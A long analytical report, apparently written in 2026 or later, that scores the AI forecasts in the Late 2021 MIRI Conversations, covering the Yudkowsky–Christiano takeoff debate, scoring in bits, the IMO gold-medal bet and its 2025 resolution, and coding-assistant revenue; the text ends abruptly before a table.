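# How the AI Forecasts in the 2021 MIRI Conversations Have Fared: Pessimists and Gradualists Scored on 2022 to 2025

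## The 2021 dialogues and how their forecasts can be scored

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are chatroom logs in which researchers argued about how artificial intelligence would develop and how dangerous it would become. The talks ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published them from November 2021 to early 2022 and deliberately left the transcripts raw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, takes part in nearly every log. The series page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists other participants, including Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Richard Ngo of OpenAI. The series closed with an open discussion, in which several participants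 offered to answer questions on 2 March 2022.

Many of the logs concern alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, but most of the forecasts come from an argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that this period would be gradual. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, and on 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky did so live, pasting in passages and answering them for nearly five hours before Christiano joined the chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued past midnight, resumed the following week with Cotra and Shulman, and continued in October and November. They also argued in the comments under the published logs, where they gave some of their most checkable numbers, including odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

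The dispute predates the essay. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, traces it to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, as industrialization had. Alexander explains that the speed matters because a slow takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems and persuade governments, while a fast one would require the safety work to be ready beforehand, when conventional opinion still put powerful AI decades away.

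In this report, a pessimist is someone who expects AI to become dangerous abruptly, with little economic warning. Yudkowsky is the main example. A gradualist, such as Christiano or Cotra, expects AI's abilities and economic effects to grow fairly continuously up to and through the dangerous period. The labels describe how someone expects AI to develop, so a gradualist need not be optimistic about the outcome, and Christiano was not. In the log of 20 and 21 September, where he discusses with Cotra and Yudkowsky why AI is worrying at all, he says his basic reason has almost nothing to do with takeoff speed.

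### Two accounts of how AI improves

In November Christiano reduced his view to two claims. The first is that if many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, giant jumps should be rare and account for little of the total progress. The second is that if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. He offered both as statements about what typically happens, and he wanted to apply them to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

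This account allows for jumps in neglected fields. When a lone programmer holds the record in a field, a large laboratory can leap ahead by entering it, and Christiano thought DeepMind had done this in the board game Go. He tried to measure the leap as a trend break, meaning how far an advance exceeds the earlier trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo rating points a year. DeepMind's AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano settled on a break of about ten years. He had started the same conversation with an estimate of five or six, so even careful estimates of a trend break can change substantially.

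Christiano expected dangerous AI to come from an industry that had already received enormous investment, unlike the Go field of 2015, and to have forerunners that were nearly as capable. He also argued against foom, a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. If some system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month, and it would have reached that power first. He therefore expected AI's contribution to research to overtake the human contribution when the two were moving at similar speeds. AI's impact would then take about a year to double, then perhaps six months, then three.

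In the November exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that general intelligence has a central component that "starts working when you get enough pieces together and they coalesce". His example was the human brain. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit each other, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear plants. Chimpanzees have had almost none of that impact, though their brains have most of the same machinery. Yudkowsky argued that in some parts of the space of possible minds, a small change in design therefore brings a very large gain in ability. He compared the threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999.

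He added a reason why investors might miss it. Humans did not outrun cheetahs until very late in human history, when they had accumulated enough general intelligence to build vehicles. An investor interested only in speed would have kept breeding cheetahs. Similarly, investors could fund profitable, specialized AI while the line of work that leads to general intelligence stayed cheap and unimpressive. He also expected regulation to keep most of AI's benefits out of the economic statistics. His central expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

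Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, he argued, select for usefulness all the time and would pick up such an improvement early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason for AI's curve to differ from evolution's, but no particular reason for it to be smooth. That seems right, but Yudkowsky's own argument shows only that sudden gains are possible, and gives little indication of how often they should appear in a field full of people looking for them.

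Christiano was moderately confident in his side and did not rule out a fast takeoff. He put about 30% on one by his own definition, in which the world economy doubles within a single year without first having doubled over four years. He put 10 to 20% on "the kind of crazier world Eliezer imagines".

### Who has to make predictions

The two accounts are hard to score because they differ mainly in how they end. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments, where he wrote that his story looks like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano's looks like smooth growth that continues until it ends the world. Both men knew the forecasting literature and would extrapolate near-term trends for as long as there were trends to extrapolate, so a few uneventful years would fit either story. The clearest test is whether a burst of economic growth precedes catastrophe, but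 its result could not favor Yudkowsky until the catastrophe arrived, and both men remarked on how awkward that was.

Christiano accepted that his and Yudkowsky's near-term forecasts might coincide. If they did, he argued, then in five years Yudkowsky should not say "and see how much the world looked like I said?" or "claim credit for the worldview making great predictions". He was objecting to Yudkowsky's claim that people who find gradualist arguments convincing get caught flat-footed by events such as AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2. That claim implies that Yudkowsky's own view forecast those events better. Christiano, who said that AlphaGo had not surprised him much, offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology and let Yudkowsky choose it.

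Yudkowsky argued that people can go on the record without an opponent. He said Christiano could write down his predictions for the next five years and get credit as they came true. In his view, people deserve very little credit for saying afterwards that GPT-3 didn't surprise them, but Dario Amodei deserved some for predicting the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in advance. Christiano found this unhelpful. His forecasts felt boring to him, and if two of twenty unlikely events happened, he would need Yudkowsky's probabilities as well as his own to decide whether to listen more to Yudkowsky.

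Christiano was right on the narrow point that a comparison requires two forecasts. The same standard applied to him, since he too had claimed a record when he said that Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right about 2015 to 2020. Neither he nor Yudkowsky supported his claim with a list of dated forecasts.

A second difficulty is the choice of measure. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out in the comments that a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, can fall smoothly while new abilities appear at points nobody named beforehand. Yudkowsky responded that even as the world ended, somebody would be able to look back and find smooth trends underneath. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast revenue, jobs done or any existing benchmark, and that someone who rejected all of these ought to propose something else. If the two sides may choose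 their evidence afterwards, gradualists can nearly always find a smooth graph and pessimists a shock.

The word "field" is similarly ambiguous. One commenter on the November log observed that heavier-than-air flight was an uncrowded field when the Wright brothers entered it, whereas flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Whether the Wright Flyer counts against Christiano's two claims therefore depends on how one defines the field. Christiano replied that sudden advances by uncrowded technologies account for a small share of progress however one measures it. That answers the objection for history as a whole, but not for any single event.

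Christiano and Yudkowsky also differed in temperament. In the closing discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Christiano said that he usually answers questions with a probability distribution, while Yudkowsky tends to decline to answer because the future is hard to predict. The commenter Vaniver suggested that this is because a person who thinks in a few detailed scenarios has sharp expectations about some variables and hardly any about the rest. Such a person would not think the rest worth betting on, because an outcome there yields "at most a few bits of evidence".

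### Bits of evidence

A bit, in this sense, measures how much an outcome favors one forecaster over another. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two gave to what happened:

bits in favor of A = log₂ (A's probability ÷ B's probability)

Suppose Ann says there is an 80% chance that a new bridge will open by the end of the year, and Ben says 40%. If the bridge opens, Ann gains one bit on Ben because she gave that outcome twice the probability he did. If it doesn't, Ben gains about 1.6 bits on Ann because he gave that outcome 60% and she gave it 20%, a ratio of three. The bits add up over independent questions. A reader who began with no preference between Ann and Ben should favor the leader by 8 to 1 if the lead is three bits, and by about 1,000 to 1 if it is ten.

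Christiano worked through a similar case in the comments. If he gave 4% to each of eight surprising events and Yudkowsky gave 12%, and none of them occurred, Christiano would lead by a factor of two, or one bit. If exactly one occurred, Yudkowsky would lead by a factor of about 1.5 by Christiano's rough estimate, or 1.6 by a full calculation. Disagreements about unlikely events resolve slowly because the events usually don't occur, and both forecasters said they probably wouldn't.

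Even the outcome of the central question would be limited evidence about who forecasts better. If a confident pessimist put 95% on a fast takeoff, against Christiano's 30%, a fast takeoff would favor the pessimist by about 1.7 bits. A slow one would favor Christiano by about 3.8 bits, since he had put 70% on it and the pessimist 5%.

### The portfolio argument

Yudkowsky's best reply to the charge that he predicted nothing distinctive came from a mistake about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, had trained on 200 million. When Yudkowsky posted the news on 3 November, he said that the result, if it held up, falsified Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. The improvement could be as large as 2,000-fold by raw frame count, but the two programs had not reached the same level of play, and Gwern estimated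 a gain of about fourfold at equal performance. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain would be unremarkable. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why the argument had not stopped there, and Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. DeepMind then published similar results of its own, so outsiders had not pulled far ahead of the leading laboratory.

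Christiano argued that this had to count. A huge gain would have required him to update toward Yudkowsky's view, so he must get some credit each time an apparent shock turns out to be boring. Yudkowsky conceded the point but wrote that even sharp, jerky progress has to look slow almost all the time, much as an inefficient market looks efficient on most days. If progress is jerky before the end, "Paul wins soft steady Bayes points in most weeks" and Yudkowsky wins back a larger number once every year or two. One should therefore judge the two views on many events over time.

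A calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose a pessimist gives each month a 6% chance of containing a real jump, or about one jump every year and a half, and a gradualist gives it 1.5%. Each quiet month then puts the gradualist 0.07 bits further ahead, while the pessimist gains 2 bits on the gradualist with each jump. After 48 months, their scores would compare as follows:

| Jumps in 48 months | Gradualist's bits from quiet months | Pessimist's bits from jumps | Ahead at the end |
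|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | Gradualist, by 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2 | Gradualist, by 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4 | Pessimist, by 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6 | Pessimist, by 3.0 |

A pessimist can thus lose nearly every month and still deserve to win overall. But he needs the jumps to happen, and in the same table four years without one would leave him behind at odds of about 9 to 1. The result also depends on very few events. Reclassifying a single advance as a jump, or as business as usual, moves the score by two bits, which is enough to change the leader if it moves the count between one jump and two. So the argument works only for people who say beforehand what counts as a jump and how likely they think one is. Yudkowsky and Christiano did that for very little of what they discussed.

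Yudkowsky's wording also limits how his forecast can be scored. His claim covers worlds where progress is jerky even before the end, but the idea of a core of general intelligence does not require early jumps. Progress could be smooth for years and then make a single, fatal jump. A smooth record from 2022 to 2025 would therefore count against his expectation of early jumps, but only slightly against his expectation of a sudden one at the end.

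Isolated surprises also call for caution in scoring. Christiano said he would give a surprise like EfficientZero a probability of perhaps 10%. If such an event happens, a forecaster who had been certain of it outscores a 10% forecast by only 3.3 bits, and one who had said 30% outscores it by 1.6. Someone who cites the event afterward but gave no probability beforehand can't be scored on it.

### Rules for scoring

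The dialogues contain both explicit and implied forecasts. An explicit forecast has a number, a date or a checkable outcome. For example, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. An implied forecast follows from a stated view, but nobody put a number or date on it. For instance, Christiano's two claims imply that a small team with a clever idea will rarely beat the large laboratories at something lucrative.

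Implied forecasts need care because they often come from the forecaster's opponents. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he ought to expect AI to jump quickly to superhuman performance in lots of domains, but Yudkowsky never adopted that as his forecast. Such an inference counts for much less than one the forecaster drew or accepted himself. Yudkowsky also often said that his model permits some outcome, such as a large jump in the use of machine translation, or that he would not be especially surprised by it. These remarks count for even less. They describe a wide spread of probability, which scores slightly worse than a narrower one when the central outcome occurs and better when an extreme one does, but without numbers nobody can say by how much.

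The first step in scoring a forecast is to quote or closely paraphrase what the person said, including any conditions. The next is to record the date of the forecast, because forecasters revise their views; Christiano raised his Olympiad figure more than once in a single comment thread. The last step is to report the outcome on the measure named at the time or, if nobody named one, on more than one measure. The scoring window runs from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2025, and later events serve only to check whether a verdict held.

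The last step is to judge how strongly the outcome favors one view over the other, which is separate from whether the forecast came true. If both sides gave probabilities, this can be measured in bits. If only one did, its forecast can still earn credit against a market or general opinion, but it provides little evidence about the other side. If neither did, only a rough verbal judgment is possible, and often it should be that what happened was consistent with both views. The bits can be added up only when the questions are independent. A single boom in AI spending would raise investment, company income and chipmakers' profits together, so counting these as three successes would credit a forecaster three times for one event.

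## The forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Their forecasts covered nearly the same event, and the deadline fell within the 2022 to 2025 scoring period, so this is the clearest numerical disagreement in the dialogues.

The IMO is a yearly contest for students who have not yet started university. Each country sends a team of six, but contestants work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. About half the contestants win a medal, and about 8% win gold.

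The score needed for gold changes with the difficulty of the exam. It was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. An AI that gets no partial credit scores seven points for each problem it solves, so four problems are enough for gold if the cut-off is 28 or lower, but it needs five if the cut-off is 29.

### How the numbers arose

In the September log, Christiano and colleagues were already looking for something to bet on. Christiano offered to forecast how long AI would take to get from "median high schooler" to "IMO medalist", and he expected years rather than decades. Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano would end up extrapolating the same trend, and the offer did not lead to a bet.

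Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their probabilities in November, in the comments. Christiano had said he expected powerful AI to come mostly from imitating human behavior, which he contrasted with theorem-proving working well. Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem-proving, at least as a source of impressive, unprofitable demonstrations, and asked what it shouldn't be able to do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a public proposal to build an AI that wins gold, and said it was "significantly more than 5 years away". He guessed offhand that in five years automated solvers would get about 10% of the problems on the IMO shortlist, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities.

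Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving had a lot of unused potential, partly because its algorithms seemed a bit weird to him. He thought the field might need an equivalent of the neural-network-guided tree search that made AlphaGo possible, and that someone might already have published it. He wrote that he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the probability of a gold medal in 2024 at about 1%.

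A commenter then pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of an AI meeting the challenge by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was "at least 16%", double that figure, and that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. Christiano raised his estimate for the next three years to 2% and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025.

Christiano had been working from his memories of the 2008 contest. Looking at recent contests, he found that four problems were enough for gold more often than he had thought. He went through the contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would have done. Gold seemed unlikely in four of the ten years and tough but possible in another four. He could picture a machine winning gold in the other two, 2011 and 2015. A lab could also enter every year until it got an easy set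 of problems. Christiano wrote that he felt bad about his 4% forecast, and he raised his probability of gold to 8%. He kept 4% for a different event, an AI solving the single hardest problem, because gold depended so much on which problems were set.

### The terms

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two IMO problems, along with many from easier contests. The announcement prompted Christiano to publish final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave his own probability as below 8%, and Yudkowsky's as above 16%, that an AI "made before the IMO" would be able to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the Grand Challenge. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to revise his number and emailed him, then treated it as exactly 16%. They staked only "epistemic credit", measured in bits.

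The Grand Challenge required formal proofs that a computer can check, and it required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky called the release condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and refused to forecast it. His 16% forecast was that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which an AI could demonstrate, for example, on past IMO problems it had not trained on. Christiano did not care about the release condition either.

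The two men were therefore forecasting slightly different events. Christiano's forecast required the AI to exist before one of the four contests. Yudkowsky's gave it until 31 December 2025 and, read literally, let it choose among old papers. Christiano addressed this shortly before the 2025 contest, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on Manifold. He would have given about 10% to a version that let an AI attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year. He would have given a much higher figure to a version that allowed any past paper at any time, but he said they obviously hadn't meant that.

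In the same comment, he set out how he would judge a claim of gold. The AI could write formal proofs in any system or ordinary proofs in the style of human contestants. It got no partial credit, had to submit one proof per problem, and had four and a half hours for each day's problems. Developers had to choose their AI system before they saw the problems, and they could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best one. They could grade their own AI as long as the result looked defensible.

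### The results in 2024 and 2025

AI systems first came close to a gold medal in July 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two of the company's systems together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof, which proves statements in the formal language Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. People had first translated the problems into formal language.

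The score of 28 was one point below gold, but the systems earned either full marks or nothing on each problem, so they needed to solve one more problem to reach gold. They also took up to three days on some problems, so they would not have met Christiano's terms even with a lower cut-off.

Two companies achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's two days later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both companies used large language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in natural language.

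| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold cut-off | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Proofs | Formal | Ordinary prose | Ordinary prose |
| Time | Up to three days on a problem | 4.5 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day |
| Graders | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medalists |

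OpenAI had not entered the official grading. Instead, OpenAI's three graders marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The IMO coordinators who graded Google DeepMind's answers confirmed that they were complete and correct but, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, did not review the system that produced them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the companies' accounts of how the models ran. Christiano's rules allowed for this, since he had said he would accept a company's own grading and would give it the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments if the attempt came within a week of the contest.

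The Manifold market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a comment under Christiano's February 2022 post, it later resolved to "yes" with his confirmation. Gold in 2025 is a fair win for Yudkowsky, although neither company would have qualified under the original wording of the Grand Challenge, since neither produced formal proofs or released its model beforehand. Both forecasters had waived the release condition, and Christiano's judging rules, which he said followed their earlier discussion, accepted ordinary proofs.

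Luck in the choice of problems played a part, as Christiano had expected. More than 15% of the human contestants solved problem 3 in 2025, the highest share for a problem 3 in at least ten years. The 2024 exam was less favorable, with two problems in combinatorics, AlphaProof's weakest subject. Models already on sale were also closer to a gold medal than the announcements suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the best of four attempts, solved one problem of medium difficulty and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones.

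Christiano's offhand forecast about the shortlist fared worse than his considered one about gold. He had guessed that AI would solve 10% of the non-geometry problems after five years. Less than four years later, two systems each solved four of the five non-geometry problems on the 2025 paper. The contest uses only six problems from a longer shortlist, so the sample is small, but 80% is far above 10%.

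### The hardest problem

Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing each paper, but he thought it better to commit to a procedure. His rule selects problem 6, with two exceptions. It selects problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. Applied to the four papers, it gives these results:

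| Year | Problem selected | Reason | Solved by an AI under the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | Problem 6 was combinatorics | No |
| 2023 | 3 | Problem 6 was geometry | No |
| 2024 | 3 | Problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 6 algebra | No |
| 2025 | 6 | Problem 6 was combinatorics | No |

Christiano's 4% event did not happen in 2024. His rule selects problem 3 as the hardest when, as in that year, problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. It did solve problem 6, which only five contestants solved. If "hardest" had meant the problem that the fewest people solved, only the time limit would have kept the event from happening. Christiano included the condition about combinatorics because he expected improvised combinatorial arguments to be especially hard for machines, and he was right about that. In 2025, the one problem that neither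 company's system solved was again a hard combinatorics problem.

Christiano gave the event a 4% chance, and it did not happen. He gains nothing against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

In November 2021 Christiano also said that if an AI won gold, there was a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems, and he supposed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%. The AIs that won gold solved five. Against a 50% forecast, Christiano would have gained about 0.7 bits, most of what he lost on gold itself. But Yudkowsky did not adopt the 50%, so the gain is hypothetical.

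Commenters on the February post disagreed about which event was more likely. One would have bet on the hardest problem before gold. Another, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics contest, thought gold was much easier. He argued that a specialized AI could score 35 on a paper like the one from 2015 without being close to solving its final combinatorics problem. The 2025 scores had exactly that pattern, although they came from general language models, not the specialized solver he had in mind.

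### What one bit is worth

With the final numbers, the possible scores were:

- Gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
- No gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Someone who had trusted the two men equally, and who considers this a fair test of their judgment, should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. This is about as strong as the evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair after one toss lands heads.

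Nobody was likely to learn much from the question. If Christiano's 8% was right, he could expect to gain 0.04 bits from it, and if Yudkowsky's 16% was right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05. The first version of Christiano's post said that Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight as Christiano if Yudkowsky won. A commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote, explaining that each of them had thought about the IMO for only a few hours. Their numbers were therefore a poor measure of their broader views.

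The score also depends on which of Christiano's probabilities one uses. His earlier 4% would double his loss to 2 bits, and the 10% he later gave for a year-end deadline would reduce it to 0.7 bits. The 8% is the fairest choice because he published it as his final forecast, more than three years before the result.

Both men thought that gold would probably not happen. Yudkowsky put the chance at "at least" 16% and Christiano at 8%, so the result was a surprise of 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky, taking his figure as 16%, and 3.6 bits for Christiano. Yudkowsky may have privately held a higher figure, but he could have stated it. Christiano urged him to do so if he wanted more credit for a win, since a higher number would also have lost him more credit if he was wrong.

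In November, a commenter asked for a bet on something Yudkowsky considered well over 50% likely. Yudkowsky replied that it was hard to find anything above 75% that wasn't an obvious "slam dunk". A forecaster who spreads his probability this widely can outscore a rival with a narrower forecast without having expected the event.

How the question was chosen also matters, because people tend to do better on questions they choose themselves. Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything, and theorem-proving came up because Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about it. Yudkowsky replied under the February post that he had first named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano doubted the first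 and expected the third only after the alignment danger had arrived. That left economic growth, on which neither expected a quick answer, so theorem-proving, which favored Yudkowsky, was the only one of these questions settled by 2025.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These are changes of 1 and 1.2 bits in the odds, so he expected to learn at least as much about AI from the result as observers would learn about the two forecasters. He also said the change would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the four years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

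He was more doubtful that the result would matter to the main argument about takeoff. Investment in theorem-proving had been low and there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so a jump there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. This is consistent with what he had said about Go, but it also means a pessimist could hardly have won the central argument on this question. By 2025, the winners were two of the best-funded developers of language models, and a gradualist expects large advances to come from such companies.

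On the eve of the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He called his first estimates a classic case of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, made worse by Yudkowsky's choice of the topic they most disagreed about. He added that a wish to stay consistent had then kept his final number too low. Because he made his main correction within the same week, without any new AI result, he thought the first error revealed little about forecasting AI. That error explains his move from 4% to 8% but not progress at the 90th percentile, and he acknowledged that these biases were not the main explanation.

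He had expected that gold would most likely come from a fairly traditional theorem prover, on an exam with a gold cut-off of 28 or less. The 2024 result was close to this picture and also to Yudkowsky's, since AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Neither man had described the approach that succeeded a year later, in which general language models wrote proofs in prose.

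Yudkowsky's scenario of headlines in 2023 and victory in 2024 had the right sequence but was a year early. He did not assign it a probability, so it does not count toward his score. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky had not clarified his terms any further by the summer of 2025.

### What other forecasters expected

Christiano's 8% was an ordinary forecast for its time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports on a tournament of 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction. They made their forecasts between June and October 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's announcement of the full study. The domain experts gave gold an 8.6% chance of happening by the date it did, and the superforecasters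 gave it 2.3%. The table compares these and other figures with Christiano's final number.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold | Bits gained on Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 2.3% | −1.8 |
| Metaculus | November 2021 | About 8% | 0 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0 |
| Domain experts | June to October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.1 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 1.0 |
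| A commenter on Christiano's post | 2022 | 30% | 1.9 |
| Manifold, after an early trade | 2022 | 40% | 2.3 |

The comparison is rough because the questions differed. The Metaculus figure was for the Grand Challenge, which had an open-source rule, so Metaculus forecasters may have thought the capability itself more likely than 8%. The tournament's participants made their forecasts months after Christiano and had more evidence, yet the superforecasters still gave a lower probability than he did.

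Manifold has the best score in the table, but its early price deserves little weight. One trader said he had pushed it down from 58% to 40% and considered this "a steal". He complained that the bet would tie up his play money for years, which discourages traders from correcting a long-term price. Over three years later, just before the 2025 contest, the market was still at only 45%, even though a silver-level result was already public.

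Forecasts of the date moved much faster. In November 2021 the median Metaculus forecast for the Grand Challenge was 2039. In February 2022, *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, a forum post about the new theorem prover, cited a Metaculus community forecast of December 2032 for a separate question about AI winning gold. A second Metaculus forecast, with the forecasters weighted differently, was April 2035. Both dates were at least seven years too late.

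Yudkowsky therefore did better than most of the forecasters who gave a number. He beat the superforecasters by 2.8 bits, a larger margin than he had over Christiano. Christiano also beat the superforecasters, by 1.8 bits. In the September log, he had told Yudkowsky that he expected to outdo them on most questions about machine learning.

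## Income from coding assistants and AI companies

Christiano could discount the Olympiad result because theorem-proving was a small field with little money in it, but that argument doesn't apply to coding assistants. Programmers are expensive, so companies had strong reason to invest in tools for them. Income is also one of the measures he said he was happy to forecast.

The leading example in September 2021 was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. It turned English instructions into short programs and powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, had opened a free preview of Copilot that June.

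### A bet on Codex that came to nothing

On the first night of their debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how good Codex was. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and he expected various jumps in its ability over the years and some outside imitators. Christiano called it a radically better demonstration than its predecessors but "still not useful". He thought that such models improve steadily as developers make them larger, and that companies usually release the first version somewhat before it would be a really big deal, after which its importance grows gradually.

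He later put rough numbers on this, introducing them with "maybe something like". He expected the value of Codex to be modest compared with the cost of the research behind it. It might rise quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year. He summarized Yudkowsky's position as "who knows, could be anything" and argued that someone who held it should be surprised each time the boring thing happened.

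Yudkowsky largely accepted the summary. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and lots of programmers adopted it. That range covers almost every possible outcome, so he can get little credit for it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano considered three forms of bet. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano bet on the path he had described, while Yudkowsky bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted an over/under bet, in which one side wins if income ends above an agreed figure and the other wins if it ends below. He doubted that a commercial failure would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, but a big jump in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky then asked whether they could bet on the shape of the growth, with Christiano winning if income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky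 winning if it looked "jumpier", and how they would measure that.

Neither man answered the question about measurement. Christiano worried that the terms might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because many programmers would have to adopt the tool, so its income could grow smoothly even if its abilities jumped. Yudkowsky worried that competition would keep income well below the value the tool created. He also called any bet about the future "a hard sell", and they moved on without betting.

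### What coding assistants earned

If income doubled every year from $10 million in 2021, it would reach $20 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023, $80 million in 2024 and $160 million in 2025. This reading is generous because Christiano said the starting point would be below $10 million. If the doubling began a year later, the 2025 figure would be $80 million.

The original Codex can't be followed that far because OpenAI withdrew it from general sale in March 2023, when newer general-purpose models could do the same work. OpenAI reused the name for a different product in 2025. The fairest comparison is with Copilot, the original's direct descendant, and with two later rivals: Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, and Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that can carry out whole programming tasks.

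Microsoft reports Copilot's subscribers but not its income. GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, at $10 a month or $100 a year for an individual. Microsoft announced more than a million paying users in October 2023, 1.8 million in April 2024 and 4.7 million in January 2026, up 75% in a year. Multiplying the number of users by $100 gives a cautious estimate of yearly income, because business plans cost more. For April 2024 the estimate is $180 million, which is probably too low. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018, and press estimates had put GitHub's yearly revenue at the time of the purchase at $200 million to $300 million.

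Anysphere and Anthropic report run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled to a full year. Anysphere announced $100 million for Cursor in January 2025, over $500 million in June and over $1 billion in November. Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public in May 2025. It reported over $500 million for the product in its September funding announcement, and said in December that the figure had reached $1 billion in November.

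The table sets these figures beside Christiano's path, in millions of dollars a year:

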